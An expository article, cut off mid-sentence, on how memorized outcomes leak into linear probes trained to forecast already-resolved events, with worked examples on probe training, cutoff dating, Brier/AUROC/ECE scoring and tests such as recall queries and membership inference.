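# Knowledge-cutoff leakage in probes trained to forecast already-resolved events

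## Probes, resolved questions and the dates that matter

A forecasting probe is a small classifier that estimates the probability of a future event from a language model's internal activations while the model processes a question about the event. Training a probe requires questions with known answers, so researchers mostly use events that have already happened or failed to happen. If the language model's training text described the outcome, the probe's output may reflect a memory of the event rather than a forecast, an error called knowledge-cutoff leakage.

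Take a case from the stock market. In July 2020 Eastman Kodak announced a US government loan and its share price jumped. Suppose a researcher gives the loan news to Llama-3.3-70B, a model that Meta released in December 2024, and asks whether Kodak will close higher on the next trading day. A probe on the model's activations (the internal numbers) returns 0.97. Kodak did close higher, so the probe is right. But the training data, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out about this very case, probably include both the loan announcement and the next day's coverage of the surge. The model has then learned that a surge followed the loan, and a reading of 0.97 could come from that association just as easily as from a sound judgement about what government loans do to share prices. A thousand more questions of the same age would not help, since each correct reading has the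 same two explanations. (The probe in this example is imaginary. The paper works with answers that the model generates.)

The finance literature calls this lookahead bias. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, a workshop paper, avoids the ambiguity by choosing events that the permitted information should not be able to predict, such as who wins an election given the candidates' biographies. Success on such a task suggests that the model remembers the outcome. The paper reports evidence of the bias in the election task and in a second task, predicting companies' risk factors from their earnings calls. This evidence also comes from model outputs, not probes.

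### What a probe reads

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector of typically several thousand numbers for each token, and each layer adds its result to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has one vector per token position and layer, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) indexes the activations it extracts in the same way.

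Call one of these vectors h. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training means adjusting w and b to make the cross-entropy small, that is, the average over all training questions of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where the label y is 1 or 0. If y is 1, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30, so confident errors dominate. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Any memory of the outcome was therefore in the activations before the probe existed.

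The design varies between papers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) leaves out b and trains a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) pool the vectors of a whole sequence before the linear step. The simplest version averages them.

Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose, usually because a linear probe can read what a state encodes but is too weak to learn the task on its own. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the same reason. Even so, a probe with several thousand weights can easily overfit. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) fitted linear probes from embeddings (vectors that represent a text) to the probabilities of events,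 and the probes were near-perfect on the training set but failed on the test set. Held-out questions expose overfitting, but they don't expose leakage if the researcher draws them at random from the same years as the training questions, because the model's memory covers both sets equally well.

The label determines what the probe learns to predict. An outcome probe trains on what happened, so for the Kodak question y is 1 because the stock rose. A correctness probe trains on whether the model's own forecast was right, so y is 1 if the model answered "up" and 0 if it answered "down". On a yes/no question, one can convert a correctness probe's output into an outcome probability. If the model answers no and the correctness probe returns 0.8, the implied probability of yes is 0.2.

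*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) uses a method closely related to the outcome probe. It averages Llama-2's last-layer vectors over each news headline and fits a ridge regression (a penalised linear fit) to predict the stock's return on the next day. The output is a return rather than a probability, but the label is still the actual outcome. Llama-2's pretraining data extend to September 2022 and the evaluation runs from 2004 to 2025, so the pretraining text may cover the aftermath of every test headline except those from roughly the last three years.

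Correctness probes suit open-ended questions, where there is no yes or no to predict. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Cencerrado and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using the residual-stream vector right after the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. The probe beat chance on trivia questions but had more trouble with mathematics. The trivia result matters here because a model gets a trivia question right by having the fact stored, and a forecasting test is flawed if the model has the outcome stored.

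### The dates on the timeline

Whether a model could remember the outcome depends on the order of five dates. For example, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about who would become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. The model in this example is Qwen3-8B, whose weights anyone can download.

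| Date | What it marks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining cutoff | End of the bulk text the model learned from | No official date; asked directly, the model most often gives October 2023 or June 2024 |
| End of post-training | End of later tuning on preferences, instructions and tasks | Unpublished; April 2025 at the latest |
| Public release | The weights become available and stop changing | April 2025 |
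| As-of date | Last day whose information a genuine forecast may use | 17 June 2025, since the system retrieves news only up to a month before resolution |
| Resolution date | The answer becomes known | 17 July 2025 |

In the Kodak case the last two dates come before the first three. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) turns this ordering into a definition. A question is "leakage-eligible", or exposed for short, if it resolves after the as-of date t₀ but no later than the training cutoff T, and clean if it resolves after T. The paper's example is whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. A model with a later cutoff may recall the reported answer, while a model with an earlier one has to reason. Whether a question is exposed or clean therefore depends on the model. The Ukrainian question is clean for Qwen3-8B but exposed for any model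 whose training text runs to the end of 2025.

Exposure is possible but not established, since many resolved events left little text behind. Zhang and Stadie distinguish two forms of leakage. In answer leakage, the model has learned the outcome itself ("the economy entered recession in the autumn"). In evidence leakage, it has learned later facts that point toward the outcome, such as a wave of layoffs that summer. Neither form requires the question to appear in the training text.

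The word "clean" applies only to the outcome. Suppose a question has an as-of date in January, the model's training text ends in April, and the event resolves in June. The weights cannot contain the outcome, but they can contain three months of evidence that a January forecaster lacked. A good score may therefore reflect an honest forecast as of April, but not one as of January.

All this depends on knowing T, the knowledge cutoff after which the training data from every stage contain little or no text, and often nobody outside the developer knows it. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that a published date may refer only to pretraining, and that preference data collected afterwards may add a little knowledge of later events. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a stated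 cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, it replied that it knew of no such meeting, but when a system prompt put its cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues do not count this as proof, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed.

Asking a model for its cutoff is less reliable than reading the documentation. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates cutoffs by looking for changepoints, lists a version of DeepSeek-V3 with no cutoff from the developer, a self-reported cutoff of September 2023 and an estimated cutoff of July 2024. A researcher who used the self-reported date would label ten months of possibly exposed questions as clean.

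The safe bound on a model's knowledge cutoff is its release date, which Paleka and colleagues call a strict upper limit as long as the system prompt contains no newer facts. This bound suits probing well because researchers who need activations mostly use downloadable weights, which cannot change after release. Further training moves the limit. Chandak and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on questions that resolved up to April 2025, so the tuned model has a knowledge cutoff of April 2025, whatever the original's was. Resolution dates can also be wrong. When Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, they found that the articles sometimes report an event late, so a question that seems to resolve just after the cutoff may have had its answer before it.

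### Why researchers use resolved questions

The obvious way to test a forecasting probe is to ask the model open questions, record the probe's output and wait for the questions to resolve. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but say it can take months or years. The usual substitute is backtesting, in which researchers pretend it is some past date, ask about events that have resolved since, and score the answers immediately.

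There is even more reason to use resolved questions when training a probe, because a probe needs labels before it can produce any forecast. Fitting thousands of weights takes many labels, which past events can supply. Chandak and colleagues generated 744,963 candidate questions from 248,321 news articles and kept 52,183, all with known answers and resolution dates between January 2024 and April 2025. Under the release-date rule, all of these count as exposed for Qwen3-8B. That is probably too strict, since the model usually treats questions about 2024 as questions about the future, but nobody outside the developer can say which ones are clean. Chandak and colleagues tested on questions from May to August 2025, after the model's release.

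### Weights, prompt and question

Knowledge-cutoff leakage concerns outcomes stored in the model's weights, but a backtest can also leak answers through the prompt and through the choice and wording of questions. Forecasting systems often paste retrieved news into the prompt, and Paleka and colleagues found a search result dated January 2024 that mentioned the October 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. As an example of a question that leaks its answer, if someone in 2025 scores a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

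All of these end up in the same vector h, so a probe's score cannot be used to distinguish them. They still need different remedies, because stricter date filters on the search engine do not remove information stored in the model's weights. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) treats what it calls parametric leakage separately from leakage through web search, and uses only models whose cutoff comes before the dates of the test questions. It also cites a finding that memorized world knowledge grows roughly with the logarithm of a model's effective parameter count, so larger models would be at higher risk.

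### Three scores

Most of the evidence on leakage is a change in one of three scores. Suppose a probe gives four questions the probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first and third events happen.

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², and lower is better. Here it is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.225, against 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time.

What counts as a good Brier score depends heavily on how often the events in the set occur. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster who always states the true base rate b scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent on the first set but slightly worse than stating the base rate on the second.

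AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance level. For example, if two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative cases score 0.7 and 0.2, then 0.9 is higher than both negative scores and 0.4 is higher than only one. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Only the order counts. Divide all four probabilities by ten and the AUROC stays at 0.75, while the Brier score worsens to 0.44.

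The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean probability and observed frequency across bins of forecasts, weighted by bin size. With one bin on each side of 0.5 and equal numbers of forecasts in each, the gaps are |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.2 and |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3, so the ECE is 0.25.

A forecaster can achieve a low expected calibration error (ECE) without much insight. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who gives each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave a 1% chance of becoming pope has an ECE of exactly zero. A better-informed forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others has a worse ECE, about 0.01, but a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

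For a correctness probe, the formulas stay the same, but y records whether the model's forecast was right. In the example with four questions, if the model has memorized the outcome of the third, the outcome probe could return 0.95 instead of 0.4.

| | Brier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome remembered | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Third outcome remembered | 0.136 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

All three scores improve, and the ranking becomes perfect, although the probe is no better than before on the other three questions.

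## How a memorized outcome reaches the probe

A memorized outcome affects a probe's output in five steps. The event happens, people write about it, training stores some of that text in the model's weights, a later question brings the stored fact into the activations, and the probe puts weight on the part of the activations that carries it. Any of these steps can fail, so exposure does not always lead to leakage.

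The earlier question about Ukraine's prime minister can also be put to a model whose training text runs to the end of 2025. Yulia Svyrydenko took office in July 2025, so that text includes news reports of the vote and later articles about budgets and loans that mention her as prime minister. Training the model to predict these articles adjusts its weights in a way that ties her name to the office. A researcher then asks whether Svyrydenko will become prime minister by 17 July, with an as-of date in June. Her name and the title bring the association into the residual stream, regardless of the date in the prompt. If the probe was fitted on other questions to a direction in h that corresponds to the answer yes, and the association lies along that direction, the probe returns a high number.

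A model can learn about an outcome even if the question never appears in its training text. Zhang and Stadie describe this with a causal graph in which the state of the world after the as-of date both settles the outcome and generates what they call bridge data, the text that people write between the as-of date and the training cutoff. A model that trains on bridge data therefore picks up information about the outcome. A search of the training corpus for the benchmark's questions could find nothing even if the model has learned about their outcomes this way.

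Leakage in their sense is the difference between the model and an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the bridge data. The same definition works for probes, but applying it requires training a probe on each model and comparing the two probes.

Zhang and Stadie also assume that leaked information helps on balance, though it may not help on every question. If the press had spent early July confidently predicting a different prime minister, those articles would pull the forecast the wrong way. Zhang and Stadie say that their estimates measure net leakage, in which such misleading cases can cancel helpful ones. So a mediocre score on exposed questions doesn't prove that the model absorbed no leaked information.

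### When a stored fact becomes readable

A linear probe can use a fact only if the activations encode it roughly linearly at the position the probe reads. A model can store a fact without meeting this condition, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed with artificial data in *Physics of Language Models*. They wrote biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained small GPT-2 models on them from scratch. In the simplest version, each person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order.

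After 540 passes through this text, the model could continue the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a nearly linear probe on the model's last layer to predict each person's employer. The probe's accuracy jumped to almost 100% at the token just before the employer's name, but at earlier tokens it was about 2%, hardly better than guessing. The model had linked the employer to the sequence of facts before it, such as birth date and place of study, rather than to the person.

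The probe did much better when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. It could then read all six facts with nearly 100% accuracy once the name had appeared. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the model itself answered questions about the other half with 96.6% accuracy, up from 9.7% with a single biography.

Some events are reported in much more varied wording than others. Thousands of reporters describe a national election in their own words, while a minor tribunal ruling may get one agency story that other sites copy. If the biography results carry over to news, a probe should be able to read the election result from the candidates' names, but not the ruling from the names of the parties.

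Thin coverage of an event is only weak protection against leakage, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, the model also got better at answering questions about the rest. And if the model can recall a fact only after certain text, a probe can read that fact once the text appears in the prompt. This matters because forecasting prompts often include news articles. In the Kodak example, later coverage of the surge would have repeated the loan announcement, so including the announcement in the prompt may lead the model to recall the surge when the company's name alone would not. Applying these findings to forecasting probes is an extrapolation, because they come from artificial biographies and models with a few hundred million parameters.

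Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) later studied models trained on real, public text in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They examined 25 relations, such as that between a country and its largest city, and for each fitted one linear map from the model's internal state for the subject to its state for the object. They tested the map by using it to edit the subject's state and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. The edits worked more than 90% of the time once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

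Whether a model reached that count early or late in pretraining made no difference. An outcome from the last months before the cutoff may therefore be as readable as an old one if enough people wrote about it.

Outcomes mentioned fewer than 1,000 times may still leak. The counts are averages over whole relations, and a probe can answer one yes/no question without a single map that works for every subject. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though star and constellation appeared together about 21 times on average and the linear map worked in 44% of cases. Merullo and colleagues do not establish how the model does this.

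Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, searched the public training text of OLMo 2 for names that occur exactly once and had another model write multiple-choice questions about them. The 7B version of OLMo 2 answered 54% of these correctly, compared with 87% for frequent names. But a linear probe that used the hidden states to separate correct from incorrect cases scored about the same on the rare names (84%) as on the frequent ones (82%).

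In their abstract, Ye and colleagues compare the 84% directly with the 54%. But they warn that absolute values are not comparable across their metrics, so comparing rare names with frequent ones is safer. Their search matched exact names, so some facts may have had more support in the training text than they counted.

### Facts the model does not state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measures how much more a model's activations contain than its outputs express. It defines knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it has read the question and a candidate answer.

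The test covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe detected more knowledge than any output-based method for every model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

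One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma assigned "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe assigned 0.47 to "Volvo Buses" and 0.02 to "BMW".

If this carries over to news events, a model that answers "I don't know" when asked who won an election can still leak the winner to a probe. This is an inference, because Gekhman and colleagues tested neither news events nor forecasting probes. Their result is also about recognition, since their probe saw each candidate answer. A yes/no forecasting question also supplies a candidate answer ("Will Svyrydenko become prime minister?"), but an open question ("Who will become prime minister?") does not, so the probe has only what the model recalls unaided.

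Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, so that the activations would contain the truth about each candidate answer and the probe could learn to find it. They call this knowledge-aware probing. A researcher who trains an outcome probe on exposed questions unintentionally does much the same thing.

### Two signals in one probe

Training a probe does not favour judgement over memory. It reduces cross-entropy by putting weight on whatever predicts the label, and a memory of the outcome predicts it very well. The following example uses invented numbers to show the consequences.

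Suppose that half of all events happen and that the activations carry two signals. One reflects the model's judgement and is right 65% of the time. The other reflects memory of the outcome. It is present on 60% of exposed questions and is right 95% of the time when present. Each signal is coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the memory signal is coded as 0 when absent. The two signals' errors are independent.

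The best weight for a signal that is right with probability a is its log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). This comes to ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62 for the honest signal and ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the memory signal. With enough training questions, the probe settles on

p = σ(0.62 × honest + 2.94 × memory).

When the signals disagree, the memory signal determines the probe's answer because it has the larger weight. On exposed questions the probe is therefore right 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 65% = 83% of the time. On clean questions the memory signal is zero, so accuracy is 65%. The 83% figure overstates how accurate the probe will be on clean questions, though the probe itself has not gotten worse.

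The memory signal may not stay silent on clean questions, because they mention many of the same people and institutions as exposed questions. For example, a question about whether a prime minister will survive next month's confidence vote may evoke the vote she survived last year. Suppose the memory signal fires on 20% of clean questions and is right on only half of those. Accuracy on clean questions then falls from 65% to 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% = 62%.

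The loss of accuracy is only three percentage points, but the probe's forecasts are far too confident. When the spurious memory signal agrees with the real forecasting signal, the probe gives its answer 97% probability and is right 65% of the time. When the two disagree, the probe follows the memory signal with 91% confidence and is right only 35% of the time. The Brier score over all clean questions worsens from 0.228 to 0.269. Answering 0.5 every time would score better, at 0.25, even though the probe picks the right side 62% of the time.

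A real probe has thousands of weights and can also learn shortcuts that have nothing to do with the language model's memory. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a probe trained to separate one memorized text from one control text reached 100% accuracy on every model tested, but had learned only the tokens of the two texts rather than anything about memorization. The paper therefore tests its probes on texts they weren't trained on. In forecasting, a probe trained on twenty questions about the same election could similarly learn to associate the winner's name with "yes".

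### A wrong score and a wrong probe

Leakage in the test set makes the score wrong. Leakage in the training set can make the probe itself wrong, and then an accurate score on clean questions only reports the damage. The example gives these accuracies when the memory signal misfires on 20% of clean questions:

| Trained on | Tested on exposed questions | Tested on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed questions | 83% | 62% |
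| Clean questions | 65% | 65% |

The second row is flat because the memory signal is noise in clean training questions, so the probe learns to give it no weight. In the last column, the score is three points lower when the probe is trained on exposed questions. Someone who trains and tests on exposed questions sees only the 83% result.

This depends on the two signals having separate directions in the activations, but a remembered outcome could appear as a very strong belief along the same direction as an ordinary hunch. A probe trained on clean questions would then pick up memories too, and it would also score 83% on exposed questions. There would be nothing wrong with the probe, but the test would still be useless as a measure of forecasting. None of the experiments above establishes which account is right for news events.

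Leakage in a probe's training set also makes it harder to measure leakage from scores. Zhang and Stadie's formula for how much leakage inflates scores assumes that leakage has no effect on questions that resolve after the cutoff. This is reasonable for the forecasts of a frozen model, whose weights cannot contain later outcomes. But they note that spillover onto questions the model has not memorized would violate the assumption. A probe's memory signal causes such spillover when it misfires on those questions. A split by date can keep leaked questions out of the test set, which protects the score, out of the training set, which protects the probe, or out of both.

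### Penalties and layers

Training on exposed questions can also reduce the weight a probe gives to the honest signal. Researchers usually penalize large weights to prevent overfitting, as *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* does for its probes. A weight then stays large only if it reduces the loss by enough to offset its penalty. On questions where the memory signal is present, the loss is already low, so a large weight on the honest signal reduces it little further.

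In the two-signal example, adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss shrinks the honest weight from 0.62 to 0.43 if the probe trains on clean questions with an inactive memory signal, and to 0.35 if it trains on exposed questions. The difference is modest here, but a real honest signal is probably faint and spread over many weights, which a penalty can shrink more easily.

A memorized outcome can also reach the probe through the choice of layer. Sarfati and colleagues tried all 36 layers of their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model and found that layers 19 to 24 separated right from wrong forecasts best. Gekhman and colleagues likewise trained a probe on every layer and kept the one that did best on a development set. They wanted the layer with the strongest recall, but a forecasting researcher who compares layers on exposed validation questions will make the mistake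 of selecting for recall without noticing.

Suppose one layer has an honest signal that is right 65% of the time and no memory signal. Another has a weaker honest signal, right 60% of the time, plus the memory signal from before. On exposed validation questions, the first layer scores 65% and the second scores 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%. The researcher picks the second and gets at most 60% on clean questions. Testing on clean questions would measure that 60% correctly but wouldn't show that a better layer was available. The same problem can affect the choice of token position and penalty strength.

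### What a correctness probe learns

A correctness probe leaks differently because its label records whether the model answered correctly, not what happened. If the model has memorized the outcome, it will usually answer correctly, which makes the label 1 whether the answer was yes or no. The probe can therefore predict the label by detecting that an event is familiar to the model and associating familiarity with correct answers, without decoding the outcome itself.

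In a parallel case from mathematics, *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* trained correctness probes on a mix of easy problems, of which Qwen3-8B solved 85%, and hard ones, of which it solved 32%. After four tokens of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.84 on the mix, but 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. Knowing only which group a problem came from would give an AUROC of about 0.77 on the mix, so the probe could get much of its score by telling easy problems from hard ones.

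*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with a baseline that included question difficulty. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little to the baseline's predictions across questions, but they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. In a backtest that mixes remembered and forgotten events, familiarity could confound comparisons across events as difficulty does across questions.

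Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe also had most of its signal early, with an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The model answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the retrieved news mentioned the right answer, and only 26% to 33% when it did not. A correctness probe could therefore do well by detecting that the model has an answer available, from either the prompt or its weights. These figures don't show how much of the 0.76 comes from this.

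Ye and colleagues tested probes on trained content and on events after the model's release. The 32B model's probe scored 71% to 78% on trained content and 51% on both sets of later events, as one would expect if it relied on familiarity. However, they had removed every later question that any of their three models answered correctly in open-ended form. Many of the remaining correct multiple-choice answers were presumably lucky guesses, which leave a correctness probe little to detect. The score on one of the two sets also rose to 70% when the prompt included five worked examples, so the 51% scores are weaker evidence of a drop than they first appear.

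On clean questions, a probe that relies on familiarity can fail in two ways. If all the events look equally unfamiliar, it gives them similar scores and its AUROC drops toward 0.5. If the people are famous but the outcome is unknown, as with the next presidential election, it may return 0.9 for a forecast that is little more than a guess. If the model answered no, that 0.9 converts to a 10% chance of yes, an estimate based only on the candidates being well known.

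## Finding the questions whose outcomes the model already knows

Two questions that resolved in the same week are equally exposed to leakage, but the model may have learned only one of the outcomes. A test that identified which one would let a researcher discard that question and keep the other. Researchers have tried four kinds of test, and only the last uses activations.

| Test | Input | Output |
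|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | The event and its date, without any news | How strongly the model commits to an answer |
| Unpredictable events | Information that cannot settle the outcome | Accuracy above chance |
| Membership inference | A piece of text | A score for how familiar the text is to the model |
| Familiarity probe | Activations on the question | Probability that the event precedes the cutoff, or that the model has the fact |

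### Asking for the outcome

The simplest test is to ask the model what happened. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the prompt gives a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asks whether the share price closed up or down. The model may answer only "up", "down" or "unknown", and the prompt tells it to choose "unknown" if it does not recall. The paper then reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the three words and defines

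lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down).

A value near 1 means the model commits to a direction, and a value near 0 means it abstains. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B assigns "up" a probability of about 0.9999, although the prompt does not mention the loan.

Between 2012 and 2023, the propensity was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the company-days in the sample and essentially zero for about 42%. The yearly average peaked at 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, just after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023, none of the 7,806 queries reached 0.0001. Apparent memory was much lower for a similar query about whether a company's capital expenditure rose or fell in a given quarter. The propensity exceeded 0.5 for only 2.1% of company-quarters before the cutoff and for none after it.

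This sharp drop suggests the measure tracks memory, but a model might also learn to abstain whenever a question mentions a late date. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused 147 questions, all about events after its cutoff. It refused none of the 296 questions about earlier events, though it got 156 of them wrong. If Llama-3.3-70B behaves similarly, part of the drop reflects the date in the prompt. The date can't explain all the abstentions, because Llama also abstained on many company-days before 2024.

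A high propensity shows only that the model commits to an answer, so the paper tests whether the answers contain any information by regressing the stock's return on P(up) − P(down), with controls for the company and the date. The coefficient is 0.264, with a t-statistic of 3.53 (the estimate divided by its standard error, where values above about 2 usually count as significant). A stock that the model confidently recalls as rising therefore returned about 0.26 percentage points more than one for which it assigned equal probabilities to up and down. The coefficient is 0.306 (t = 3.59) in the half of the sample with the higher propensity and indistinguishable from zero (t = −0.33) in the other half.

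So the model has a faint memory of these outcomes. When P(up) − P(down) is one standard deviation higher, the return is higher by only about 3% of a standard deviation. The date controls remove market-wide moves, so this estimate leaves out anything the model remembers about days when the whole market rose or fell. Even so, the link would be many times stronger if the model remembered the direction every time it committed to one, which means many of its confident answers are probably guesses.

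A second regression tests whether the memory reaches the forecast. Here the model reads a headline and classifies it as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Leaving out the same controls, the regression is

return = φ × forecast + η × propensity + δ × (forecast × propensity) + error.

The coefficient δ measures how much more strongly the forecast predicts the outcome when the model reports remembering it. For returns, δ is 0.162 (t = 3.64). A forecast one step higher goes with a return that is 0.141 percentage points higher when the propensity is 0 and 0.303 points higher when it is 1. For capital expenditure, δ is also positive but only just significant (t = 2.01).

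The model's confidence in its forecast cannot replace the recall query. δ stays at 0.163 when the analysis also includes the probability the model gives its chosen label and the interaction of that probability with the forecast.

For 2024, δ is not significant (t = 1.06), as expected if memory drives it. But the propensity hardly varies in that year, so the regression has little power to detect an effect, and its null result is only weak support for the memory explanation.

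### What the interaction can miss

The regression rests on a simple model of contamination:

forecast = μ + γLε.

Here μ is the best forecast possible without knowing the outcome, ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, L is how much of the outcome the model has memorized, and γ is how much of that memory it uses. If γL is 1, the forecast equals the outcome.

At a conference in May 2026, Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (the paper's earlier title), pointed out that perfect memory can escape this test. The slope of the outcome on the forecast is

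(Var μ + γL Var ε) / (Var μ + γ²L² Var ε).

If the two variances are equal, the slope is 1 with no leakage, 1.2 when γL is 0.5, and 1 again when γL is 1. So if the model has memorized half of the outcomes perfectly and the other half not at all, the slope is the same in both halves and δ is zero, even though half of the forecasts are memorized answers. A δ of zero therefore does not rule out leakage. The June 2026 version of the paper claims only that a positive δ indicates leakage, provided the slope does not fall as memory increases.

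A positive δ could also arise without memory. Companies and days with a high propensity tend to attract the most coverage, and news about a large company in a crisis may be easier to interpret. He suggests comparing events of similar prominence, and repeating the analysis with recall queries that name the wrong company or the wrong date. If memory is responsible, only queries with the correct company and date should produce the effect.

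Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, used two other recall checks on currency forecasts. In the first, Izadyar gave GPT-4o undated economic data releases and asked for the year of each. About 5.6% of the answers were right, against roughly 3.4% for random guessing over the 29 years in the data. This suggests the model could not place the releases in time, though it might still associate certain figures with what followed. In the second, Izadyar built a "pure hindsight" portfolio from what the model recalled about monthly currency returns. The forecasting strategy's returns were unrelated to this portfolio's. A researcher could test a forecasting probe similarly by putting the recalled answer and the probe's output into one regression to see what the probe adds beyond recall.

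### Events that nobody could have predicted

A different approach avoids asking the model what it remembers. Write the outcome as

Y = μ(X) + ε,

where X is the information available on the as-of date, μ(X) is the best forecast from it, and ε is the later surprise. Nothing known on the as-of date can be correlated with ε. An honest forecast f must therefore satisfy the orthogonality condition

Cov(f, ε) = 0.

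The forecasts must not be systematically higher when the surprise turns out to be positive. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* defines lookahead bias as a violation of this condition.

Normally nobody can check the condition, because calculating ε requires μ(X), which nobody knows. But when events are close to coin flips given the information, μ(X) is always 0.5 and ε is Y − 0.5, so any correlation between forecast and outcome violates the condition. The paper's election task uses US House races won by between 0.5% and 2%, and the model named the winner 70–80% of the time.

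In another of the paper's tests, a model predicted companies' risks for 2020 from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the outputs, though the term did not exist when the calls took place. A term like this shows that a particular output drew on later knowledge, and researchers can search a model's reasoning for later facts in the same way.

The election test can show that a model remembers some outcomes in a group of questions, such as close House elections before a certain year, but not which ones. A model that remembers nothing still gets about half of the elections right, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a model remembers that outcome. A model that remembers nothing would get at least 8 out of 10 right about 5% of the time, but at least 75 out of 100 less than once in a million tries.

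Both results come from model outputs, but the election test does not require the forecast to be text. A researcher could include a few hundred coin-flip events in a probe's test set and calculate the AUROC on these alone. A value reliably above 0.5 would point to memory, provided that the wording of the questions does not reveal the outcomes. For example, if every question asked whether the eventual winner would win, a probe could score well on ordinary questions by learning to predict yes. Half of the questions should therefore name the loser.

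Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a model that can't recall the House races may still recall wars and central bank decisions. The paper calls its tests one-sided.

It also warns against relying on comparing scores before and after the cutoff, because some periods are easier to predict than others. For example, in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a stock forecast one step higher went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher before the cutoff and 0.44 points higher in 2024, after the cutoff. Performance did not fall, so this comparison would have missed the earlier leakage that the recall queries point to.

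### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. It usually takes as input the text and the probability the model assigns to each token. If these probabilities are unusually high, the text may have been in the training data.

*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested five scores of this kind on seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The simplest is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least probable 20% of tokens, and Min-K%++ also adjusts for how hard each position is to predict. Of the other two scores, one divides the loss by a measure of how well the text compresses, and the other divides it by the loss of a reference model. The prompts were short templates about 50 large US companies, such as "AAPL shares rose on January 15,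 2021 as investors reacted to".

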